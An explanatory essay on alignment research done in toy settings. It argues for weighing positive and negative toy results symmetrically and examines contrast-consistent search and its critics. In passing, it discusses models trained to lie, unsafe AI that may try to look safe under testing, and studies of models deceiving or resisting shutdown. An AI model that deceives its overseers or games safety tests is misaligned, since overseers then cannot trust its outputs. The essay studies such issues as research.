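# Toy settings behind positive alignment results, and whether negative results are held to the same standard

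## Why alignment methods are first tested in toy settings

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Many of its methods are for systems whose answers people cannot check, because the questions are too hard or the answers are too long and complicated. Nobody can fully test these methods today, so researchers experiment on substitutes, such as a network with a handful of neurons, a guessing game with pictures of digits, or a small language model standing in for a human supervisor.

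A *toy setting* is an experiment that uses a small model, synthetic data or a simplified stand-in to learn about a harder problem that researchers cannot yet test directly. That harder problem, such as people supervising an AI system more capable than they are, is the *target setting*. The researchers who build these experiments use the word "toy" themselves, and it is not meant as an insult.

### Why the target setting is out of reach

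A standard way to align a chat assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This depends on raters who can tell good output from bad. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly, so training would reward code that looks right even if it is wrong or unsafe.

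*Scalable oversight* techniques are meant to keep supervision reliable when AI systems broadly exceed human abilities. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that these techniques were hard to test because no such system existed at the time.

Better models shrink that difficulty and sharpen another. To score an experiment, researchers need *ground truth*, the known correct answers. Where a model outperforms every available expert, there may be no answer key. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that for tasks people cannot evaluate, nobody will have ground truth labels, and that they used such labels only because their experiment needed scoring. So the experimenter is in a bind. A task with an answer key is usually a task on which somebody can check the model, and then it is not quite the target setting. (Games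 are a partial exception, since the rules settle who won even when no spectator could follow the moves.)

Researchers also test alignment methods in toy settings because testing them on powerful systems can be dangerous. In *Testbed evals*, Joshua Clymer gives two reasons why AI safety is hard to measure. Behaviour can look good without being good, and some behaviour appears only in circumstances where observing it would be risky. For example, a developer cannot safely give a powerful system the means to do serious harm just to see whether it would use them.

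Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute contrast alignment research with capabilities research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). A capabilities team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. The equivalent measure for alignment would be whether the deployed model takes a misaligned action, which no team knows before deployment. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker and safer models, then decide how far the results apply to the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues count this decision among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

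More capable research tools have not removed the problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which studies automated work on ten specific alignment failures, notes that its evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in deployment.

### Three kinds of toy setting

Toy settings differ in what they simplify. Some use a smaller model, some use a simpler task, and some keep the relation between supervisor and system but change who or what fills each role.

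*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used very small networks and synthetic data to study how a neural network can represent more features, meaning properties of its input, than it has dimensions. This is hard to study in a large language model because nobody has a list of its features. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. Because the researchers had chosen the features themselves, they could check exactly how the network represented each one. However, they wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

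In debate, a proposed alignment method, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that the judge can follow the argument even without being able to answer the question alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on a simplified task, using images of handwritten digits, because the language models of 2018 were far too weak to debate in natural language. Two debaters see the whole image, claim different digits, and take turns revealing single pixels to a judge who sees nothing else. The debaters have more information than the judge but are not more intelligent in general, which the paper describes as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Simplified tasks are still used. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) checked a mathematical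 model of oversight on a modified version of Nim, a game of taking counters from piles, before applying it to four more elaborate games.

Burns and colleagues studied a weak supervisor training a stronger model, using a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes, and compared its answers with the correct ones. The tasks were ordinary ones with known answers, and only the gap in ability between the two models stood in for the future gap between people and machines.

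A *sandwiching* experiment is similar to the role-play but keeps the human supervisor. Bowman and colleagues developed it from a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. In their medical example, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians then grade the outcome. The supervisors are real people, and the artificial element is the rule that they can't consult experts. Even this was too cumbersome for a first attempt, so in their own experiment Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with existing answer keys.

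An experiment can be a toy in several respects at once. The digit debate, for example, has a simplified task and uses a small neural network as the judge instead of a person. A larger experiment is also not necessarily closer to the target setting. An experiment on GPT-4 without humans may resemble that setting less, in the respect that matters for a given method, than a smaller experiment with human supervisors.

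### Terms for reading the results

A *positive result* is a finding that a method worked in the setting where researchers tried it, and a *negative result* is a finding that it did not. Neither term implies that the finding is welcome.

A new method's result counts as positive only if the method outperforms a simpler one, called the *baseline*. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to get answers to yes–no questions from a language model's internal workings without using labelled answers. Their baseline was the model's output when asked the question directly. They also reported a ceiling, a classifier with access to the correct answers. A weak baseline can make almost any method look good, so the same method may have a positive result in one study and a negative result in a later study with a stronger baseline.

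The classifier in such an experiment is a *probe*: a small model, usually linear, that researchers train on a larger model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. Write φ(x) for the list of activations that the text x produces. A linear probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

where θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b until p(x) tracks some property of interest, for example whether the statement x is true. The larger model itself does not change.

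*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or tune a method and the data used to test it. In Clymer's example, a model learns honesty from questions a fifth-grader can answer and is then tested on questions that take a PhD. He proposes this as practice for the step from questions people can check to questions they cannot. He also asks what makes the two steps alike, and argues that if there is nothing special about going from easy to hard, researchers should also test shifts between subjects and between personas.

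A toy result *transfers* if it also holds in the target setting or in a setting closer to it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) gives a modest example. Earlier work had suggested that training a model on text from a different model can damage its abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy isolated the effect in a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored lower on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, after training on another model's reasoning than after training on reasoning in its own words. They also found a loss of ability in a 32-billion-parameter model that another team had trained for alignment on text from Claude Opus. Mixing in the 32-billion-parameter model's own answers to unrelated questions recovered most of the lost ability. The result transferred to a larger model and a more serious use, but this is still far from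 supervising a system whose work humans can't check. Since nobody can run that target setting, researchers can for now only demonstrate transfer to settings closer to it.

A result from a toy setting may not transfer to the target setting if there is a *disanalogy*, a stated difference between the two settings that could change the result. The blog post *Toy problems* quotes the statistician Charles Geyer, who warned teachers that readers may draw conclusions that fail outside a toy problem unless teachers take great care to point out which of its features resemble real applications and which do not.

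Differences between a toy setting and the real problem can make a method look better or worse than it is. In their weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues warn that their results could be too optimistic, because their large models had probably met many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, in the human-written text of their original training. Superhuman knowledge may not appear in such text and may be harder to draw out. A method can also look worse than it is, because today's model may lack the skill to do its part well when a more capable successor would have it.

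### The case for toy problems

Testing alignment methods on toy problems first is generally reasonable, partly because it is faster and cheaper. The weak-to-strong set-up works with any pair of a weaker and a stronger model and on any task with a score. It needs no human participants, so a researcher learns quickly whether an idea has failed. Sandwiching with real people is slower and more expensive, because researchers have to recruit participants, pilot the instructions and pay for many hours of concentrated work. A new and clumsy method would rarely justify that expense, but researchers can still try it on a toy problem.

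Because small models take little compute to train, toy settings also help researchers isolate one difficulty. A method's success on a full-scale system might have many explanations, whereas in a toy setting researchers can vary one factor and hold the others fixed. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to put its final answers in a box, using only mathematics questions, and then asked it about other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer also began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. They also tried a neutral sentence that did not mention boxes and got 62.5%, which they cannot explain. Without that extra run, which might well have been too expensive on a large system, the improved generalisation would have been attributed entirely to stating the reason for the behaviour.

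Clymer compares such experiments to the testbeds of aerospace engineering. Engineers test components in wind tunnels and pressure chambers because testing them by launching a rocket is expensive. The comparison is fair up to a point, but engineers do eventually launch the rocket. Clymer also notes that an unsafe AI system may try to look safe, unlike unsafe systems in most industries.

The last part of the defence of toy settings is that researchers can later discard solutions that do not scale. On this view, success in a toy setting justifies only a harder test of the method, without committing anyone to it.

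## What equal treatment of positive and negative results requires

When a method fails in a toy setting, its defenders can reply that the setting was too artificial for the failure to matter. They may be right, but the method's earlier successes usually came from toy settings too, and a good reason to dismiss the failure may also be a good reason to dismiss those successes.

A *discount* is how much less weight a reader gives a result because it came from a toy setting. Under the *symmetric standard*, anyone who gives a reason for discounting a toy negative result must also apply that reason to every toy positive result it fits.

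The same rule holds in other sciences. Science-Education-Research's *Can we be sure that fun in the sun alters water chemistry?* applies it to measurements of a river on different days. If an expected change in the water doesn't appear, a researcher may blame some uncontrolled factor. But such a factor could also have produced an expected change, for example if the first day was sunnier or a local factory discharges waste on public holidays.

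### The rule in terms of odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows why the symmetric standard holds. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a method works in the target setting, and somebody tries it in a toy setting, where it either succeeds or fails. Let *a* be the chance that it succeeds in the toy if it works in the target setting. Let *b* be the chance that it succeeds in the toy if it does not work in the target setting. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 50% means odds of 1. Then:

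odds after a success = earlier odds × a / b

odds after a failure = earlier odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

Each fraction is a *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a defender claims that a failure in this toy would tell us nothing. Then a method must be equally likely to fail whether or not it really works, so (1 − a) / (1 − b) equals 1 and a = b. The method is then also equally likely to pass in either case, so a / b equals 1 and a success in the same toy would have told us nothing either.

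### Equal treatment does not mean equal weight

Under the symmetric standard, a success and a failure can move a reader's belief by different amounts. Here are two imaginary toy settings, for a reader whose belief starts at 50%.

| | a | b | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy toy | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61% | 11% |
| Hard toy | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |

Almost every method that works in the target setting will also succeed in the easy toy setting, so a failure there is strong evidence against a method. A success is only weak evidence for it, because most methods that don't work in the target setting also succeed in the easy one. In the hard toy setting, even a good method usually fails, so a failure is only weak evidence against a method, while a success is strong evidence for it.

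In both toys the more surprising result moves the reader further. The reader expects the easy toy to produce a success 77.5% of the time, and 77.5% of 61 plus 22.5% of 11 is about 50, the reader's original belief. For any test, the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, equals the earlier belief. So if a success would raise the reader's confidence, a failure must lower it at least a little.

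Giving little weight to a failure and a lot to a success is therefore consistent only for someone who thinks the toy setting was a hard test. If a defender starts at 50% confidence in the method, drops only to 45% after the failure, and would have risen to 80% after a success, the formulas require *a* to be no more than about 23%. The defender must have expected a working method to fail this test at least three times in four. It is fair to ask whether they said so before the result came in.

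Most discounts are partial, and they also weaken both positive and negative results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the easy toy has nothing to do with the target setting, in which case the method succeeds in the toy 77.5% of the time whether or not it works in the target setting. A success then raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 56% instead of 61%, and a failure lowers it to 31% instead of 11%. This doubt roughly halves the effect of each result.

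### Reasons for weighing the results unequally

There are several good reasons to give a failure more or less weight than a success, though each has conditions.

The most common objection is that the toy is easier or harder than the target setting. The table shows that this objection is legitimate, but claims that the toy is harder need some care. Defenders often say that the model in the experiment was too weak. If that lowers *a* in the easy toy from 0.95 to 0.7 and leaves *b* at 0.6, a failure lowers the reader's confidence only to 43%, but a success also raises it only to 54%, so both results are weaker evidence. A success becomes more impressive only if the model's weakness also makes a bad method much less likely to succeed. A toy can also be easier than the target in one respect and harder in another, and then anyone who raises the objection has to argue for which difference matters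 more, not just call the setting a toy.

A second reason is logical, since one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but one white swan does not prove it. In *Publication Prejudices*, the psychologist Mahoney (1977) drew on the philosopher Karl Popper to argue that only results contrary to a prediction have logical implications for a theory. In the formulas, *a* is 1 for a universal claim because the claim predicts success with certainty. A single failure therefore reduces the odds to zero, while a success only multiplies them by 1/b.

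Whether this applies depends on what the method's defenders claim. If they claim that it always works, one genuine failure is enough to refute them, as long as the claim covers the toy setting. If they claim only that it can work in some settings, one success proves the claim and no number of failures refutes it. Most claims about alignment methods fall between the two, for example that a method will usually help once models are more capable. A failure can lower confidence in such a claim without refuting it. Even for a universal claim, *a* is rarely exactly 1, because real experiments contain bugs.

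Readers may also give a failure less weight, though still some, because somebody went looking for it. Suppose a critic tries ten independent versions of the easy toy setting and reports only that at least one failed. A working method with a 5% chance of failing in each version has a 40% chance of failing in at least one. For a method that doesn't work, that chance is more than 99%. The report lowers a reader's confidence that the method works from 50% to 29%, whereas a failure in a single planned test would have lowered it to 11%.

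For some claims, though, searching for failures is the right test. If defenders claim that a method holds up even when an adversary looks for its weak points, they can't object when a critic looks for them. A search that finds no failures is also strong evidence for the method. In the same example, ten successes out of ten would raise the reader's confidence in the method from 50% to 99%.

### Successes picked from several attempts

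Inventors of a method can search too. They may try it on several models, datasets or tasks and write up the one where it worked. Suppose a method that does not work in the target setting has a 20% chance of succeeding in any one toy, so that b = 0.2. If its inventors try five independent toys, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. How much this matters also depends on *a*. If a = 0.8, a success in a single planned toy takes a reader from 50% to 80%. If the reader knows only that at least one toy in five produced a success, the figure is 60%. And if the reader learns that the other four failed, it drops below 2%.

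In practice, toy settings are seldom independent. Five experiments on the same model may all succeed or fail for the same reason, which would bring the chance of a false success closer to 20%. But trying more settings still makes a false success more likely, and readers can't correct for this if they don't know how many settings the inventors tried.

Researchers can favour the results they want without being dishonest. GiveWell (2012), a charity evaluator, defines publication bias as anything that systematically pushes published results, consciously or not, towards what researchers and publishers want. This includes choices about how to interpret and present data, as well as the failure to publish disappointing studies. Young (2011) uses a cartoon in which scientists find no overall link between jelly beans and acne, then start testing subgroups. He warns that researchers often explore subgroups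 without telling readers how many questions they asked. The economists Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sorensen describe a growing concern that larger datasets and more sophisticated statistics make it easier for researchers to select the results they want.

The value of *b* in a real field is hard to know because nobody has a list of the field's false hypotheses. Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014) suggests using parapsychology, the study of psychic phenomena, as a natural experiment. Most people think these phenomena don't exist, yet parapsychologists produce experimental evidence for them about as easily as other scientists do for ordinary effects. If most people are right, enough effort can produce respectable evidence for something false. This is a reason not to assume that *b* is small in alignment research, though it doesn't give us a value.

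### When the success and the failure come from different toys

In the derivation above, success and failure are two possible outcomes of the same experiment. In practice, the method's inventors usually report a success in one setting, and critics later report a failure in another, with a different model, dataset or baseline. Each setting has its own *a* and *b*, so a defender can consistently call the original toy setting informative and the critics' toy setting worthless.

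The formulas alone cannot settle this dispute. Under the symmetric standard, the defender must name the difference from the real setting that makes the failure uninformative, then check whether the original experiment has it too. If the defender objects that the critics used synthetic data, but the inventors also used it, the objection applies to both results. If the defender objects that a small language model judged the critics' debates, and people judged the original ones, the objection applies only to the failure, so treating the two results differently is fair.

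Some cases fall in between. Both experiments may have the same disanalogy to different degrees, or critics may use the original toy setting but compare the method with a stronger baseline, which makes success harder and so changes both *a* and *b*. Readers have to estimate how much these differences matter, and reasonable people will disagree.

A reader also can't just count results. Suppose a method succeeds in one toy setting and fails in another, and the two settings are independent apart from their connection to the target setting. A reader who started at 50% should end at 54% if the method succeeded in the easy toy and failed in the hard one, but at 43% if the results were reversed.

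Because so much is left to judgement, it helps to ask defenders of a method whether they would have accepted the critics' experiment as support if the method had succeeded. If so, they considered the setting informative, and they need a reason other than the result for changing their mind.

### How scientists judge results they dislike

Experiments in psychology suggest that people, including scientists, often fail this test. In 1977 Mahoney asked 75 reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* to assess a short paper about an invented study. The study concerned whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, which was then disputed. The journal was behaviourist, and behaviourists mostly denied that rewards have this effect.

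Every reviewer received the same introduction and description of the method. Some saw results that supported the behaviourist view. Others saw the same tables and graph with the data for two of the groups of children swapped, so that the results counted against it. Another group saw no results at all. Mahoney received 67 reviews and scored them from 0 to 6, with these averages:

| | Results supporting the reviewer's view | Results against it | No results shown |
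|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Reviewers judged the same method to be considerably worse when they disliked the results. They were about as willing to publish the paper with no results as with results they liked. Two other groups of reviewers saw ambiguous results and recommended rejection more strongly than anyone else, whichever interpretation the paper gave.

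An accidental error in the paper provided more evidence. The paper described dividing eight children into three equal groups, which is impossible. Of the reviewers who saw welcome results, 25% noticed the mistake, compared with 71.4% of those who saw unwelcome ones. The symmetric standard is meant to prevent a similar problem in arguments about toy settings, where two experiments may share a disanalogy that a reader notices only in the one with the unwelcome result.

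Mahoney's groups had only 12 to 14 people each, and the difference in methodology ratings only just reached statistical significance. Different reviewers' ratings of the methodology were also almost unrelated. But larger studies have found a similar bias. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers for two medical journals read a paper that reported either a positive finding or no difference. Those who read the positive version were more likely to recommend it, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later field experiment that also found a preference for positive results, though a modest one.

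Those later studies varied whether there was an effect, while Mahoney varied whether the result suited the reviewer. A method's defenders want it to work, so a positive result is usually also the one that suits them. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that both advanced science students and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs.

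The best-known experiment on this subject is reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other across neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which design went with which finding. The students then rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the anti-deterrence study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3.

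Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found a similar pattern in the ratings. But they reject a more famous conclusion of the 1979 paper, that mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart. The original experiment had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence, so people can judge a study unfairly and still learn from it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent.

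It can also be rational to think worse of a study because of its result. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even polarisation is consistent with evaluating the evidence without bias. Someone with good reason to think a method works may reasonably suspect a bug when it fails. But *a* and *b* already include the chance of a bug, and neither depends on the reader's earlier confidence. That confidence enters the formula separately, as the earlier odds, so a reader who also shrinks the likelihood ratio because the result was unexpected counts it twice. A reasonable suspicion of bugs also does not excuse missing an obvious mistake in a paper with welcome results.

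Part of the explanation may be that people examine claims more closely when they reject them. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, produced more objections to them, and so judged them weaker. The objections may all be sound, but it is unfair not to look equally hard for objections to arguments one agrees with.

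One remedy close to the symmetric standard is to ask whether you would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In the evidence experiment, the researchers told some participants to ask themselves this question and others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. This is plausible, because telling people to be fair doesn't show those who think they already are what to do differently.

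Such instructions don't always help. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, 293 participants judged the guilt of an innocent suspect. Encouraging them to try to falsify their beliefs did not make their judgements more accurate, possibly because the instructions were too brief. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* points out that considering the opposite may also work partly by making people settle on a midpoint between two possibilities. Doing so would be a mistake here, since results from easy and hard toy settings can both justify large changes in belief in one direction.

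### Alarming results

Researchers have made a similar demand of toy experiments that appear to show a model deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these studies show only what a model does, while words like "deception" imply something about why. Some of their own experiments estimate something like *b*, the chance that a test for misalignment gives a positive result without the supposed cause. For example, other researchers had found that training a model on narrow, harmful data can make it misbehave much more widely. Gupta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences instead, and still scored 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. When they scored identical answers with different automated judges and cut-offs, the rate of misalignment varied from 3.7% to 12.9%.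 They also found that probes for deception often reacted to sarcasm, or to lines that a model was merely reciting. Waiting for strong evidence could be disastrous if the danger is real, but Gupta and colleagues argue that weak evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, and that researchers should still not describe it as settled. This seems right, because the size of a possible harm affects how probable it must be before a developer should act, but has no effect on *a* or *b*.

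## Reading a model's knowledge from its activations: contrast-consistent search

In a 2022 paper on latent knowledge, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for getting yes–no answers from a language model's activations. It is meant for models whose training has rewarded false statements. Such a model may still represent the truth internally, because knowing what is true helps with many tasks. Burns and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players benefit from lying to one another. Nobody could trust its messages, but its activations might still reveal whether it was lying.

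The target setting is therefore a capable model that knows things people cannot check and does not reliably report them.

### How the method works

CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a language model to behave this way, so searching for features that do should find the one that represents truth.

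The researchers start with a list of questions such as "Are cats mammals?" They write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to make a *contrast pair*. They run both texts through the model and record its activations at the end of each.

The activations in a pair differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. The researchers are interested only in truth, so they try to remove the effect of the final word through normalisation. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, then do the same separately for the "No" texts.

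Next they train a linear probe, which turns the normalised activations of each text into a probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for that of the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The rest is the confidence term, which is small when the probe gives at least one of the texts a probability near 0. The method needs both terms because a probe could get zero loss on the consistency term alone by giving every text a probability of 0.5, and on the confidence term alone by giving every text a probability of 0.

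To answer a question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and count anything above 0.5 as a yes.

Suppose a model's activation is a single number that averages 5 for the "Yes" texts and −3 for the "No" texts. For the question about cats, the activation is 6.4 for the "Yes" text and −3.85 for the "No" text. Subtracting the averages leaves 1.4 and −0.85. A probe with θ = 1 and b = 0 turns these into p⁺ = 0.80 and p⁻ = 0.30. The consistency term is (0.80 − 0.70)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.30² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. The probe's answer is (0.80 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.75, which means yes.

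Other probes would give this pair other probabilities:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The bottom row has the same loss as the top one but gives the opposite answer. The loss can be used to sort statements into two groups, but not to determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each test set both ways and keeping the higher accuracy. That requires the correct answers, though they also describe a way to avoid this step in principle.

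The example also shows why normalisation matters. Without it, the same probe would receive 6.4 and −3.85 and give probabilities of 0.998 and 0.02. The loss would be below 0.001, but only because the probe had detected the word "Yes", and its answer to nearly every question would be yes.

### The original evidence

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, sorting texts by topic, choosing the ending of a story, and answering questions about a passage. Their main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly. They strengthened it by shifting the threshold between the two answers so that the model gave each one half the time, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

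CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, against 67.2% for the strengthened baseline. A probe with access to the correct answers reached 83.7%. These averages leave out one model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

The gain averages four points but varies between models. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5 but did about two points worse than the baseline on RoBERTa. The average gain over the four models other than T5 is about two points.

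It is also unclear how much the loss contributed. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between the two normalised activations in each pair vary most. PCA does not use the rule that probabilities should add up to 1, yet it scored 70.1%, so most of the benefit may come from the contrast pairs themselves.

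Transferring probes between tasks gave better evidence that CCS had found something like truth. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had learned only a quirk of product reviews would be unlikely to do this.

In the experiment closest to the target setting, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would continue the pattern even though it "knew" better. Most of the models were unaffected. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But when CCS used activations from the later part of the same model, its accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%. They add in a footnote that a prefix of *correctly* answered questions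 had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA may have been confused by the unusual prompt rather than misled by the false answers.

### What made it a toy

The models were modest in size, with T5 at 11 billion parameters. Only GPT-J was purely autoregressive, meaning that it predicts text one piece at a time, as today's chat assistants do. CCS scored 61.7% on GPT-J, where guessing gives 50%. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later investigated why CCS performs poorly on autoregressive models in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, and improved its performance.

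Each question also had exactly two possible answers, and Burns and colleagues balanced the datasets so that both answers were equally common. This balance suits the normalisation step and the zero-shot baseline's adjusted threshold. People could already answer the questions, such as whether a film review is positive, so success on them is only indirect evidence about knowledge that people lack.

No model in these experiments was trying to deceive anyone. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and say they knew of no existing way to test that case. They also note that CCS requires a model that can judge whether a statement is true and does so while processing it, and that it isn't clear when this happens.

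### Distracting the probe

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, added the word "Banana" to the end of half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Many CCS probes then sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. For a companion blog post, Farquhar and colleagues polled five of the paper's six authors, who were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to directly help implement alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency.

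The result puzzled some readers. Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability, and two probabilities of 0.95 produce a very high loss of about 1.7. According to the comments under the post, the probe instead detects how the label and the added word are combined. It gives a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low one to the other two combinations. The probabilities in each pair then add up to 1, and the answer depends only on the added word. This works because the model's activations happen to encode the combination, which normalisation doesn't remove.

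Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the problem is general. Any property that divides questions into two groups, even an arbitrary one, defines a probe with zero loss on every pair. The probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0 if the question has the property, and does the reverse if it doesn't. Low loss is therefore no evidence by itself that a probe has found knowledge. The proof doesn't depend on any toy setting, but it shows only that such probes exist. The experiments were needed to show that a linear probe can represent them and that training will find them.

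### Were the prompts too artificial?

The critics themselves raised the obvious objection that real film reviews don't end with "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues thought it unlikely that "such a drastic feature" would exist in a real dataset, and described even Alice's stated opinion as "still rather artificial". In the blog post they called the added words "obviously pretty heavy-handed". They answered that people who use CCS won't always know what distractions their data contain. For example, all the questions might happen to begin with either "What" or "Why".

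They also tried less artificial prompts, with weaker results. In one experiment, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but left out her answer to the question at hand. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer on those texts, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. PCA mostly still predicted the right topic. In another experiment, they added no distraction and compared three reasonable ways of asking questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, instructions to interpret each question literally improved accuracy over the default prompt. On other models the differences were less systematic.

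In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, expecting CCS to pick up the beliefs of people who hold that stance. The experiment failed, producing only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. The possible reasons they list include a model too weak to notice the pattern and a bug in their code. Defenders of a method give similar reasons when it fails. Most of the researchers still put the chance that their hypothesis was right at about 90–95%, and one put it at 75%. They had been more confident before the experiment, and because they published the failure, readers can judge whether they lowered their confidence enough.

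The same standard applies to the original benchmarks. The misleading-prompt test is no more natural than the Alice experiments, since it also relies on text that researchers inserted to provoke an error. Anyone who dismisses the Alice experiments for that reason also has to dismiss the misleading-prompt test, which is the main evidence that CCS works when a model's output is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also used three of the original datasets and one of the original models, so any objection to those datasets or that model applies to both papers.

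The original benchmarks have another weakness. CCS might find whatever is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it is true. In an ordinary film review, once normalisation has removed the final word, the most prominent difference within a pair may well be whether "positive" or "negative" fits the review. CCS would then succeed on the benchmark even if it had no special connection with truth. In the terms used earlier, *b* is almost as high as *a*, so success is only weak evidence that CCS finds truth. The distractor prompts separate the two explanations because their most prominent feature differs from the correct answer.

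The objection still has some value, because Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in the right way, and artificial counterexamples are enough to refute that. A defender could make the weaker claim that CCS usually works on the data people really have, and "Banana" is hardly evidence against that.

### A positive result from "quirky" models

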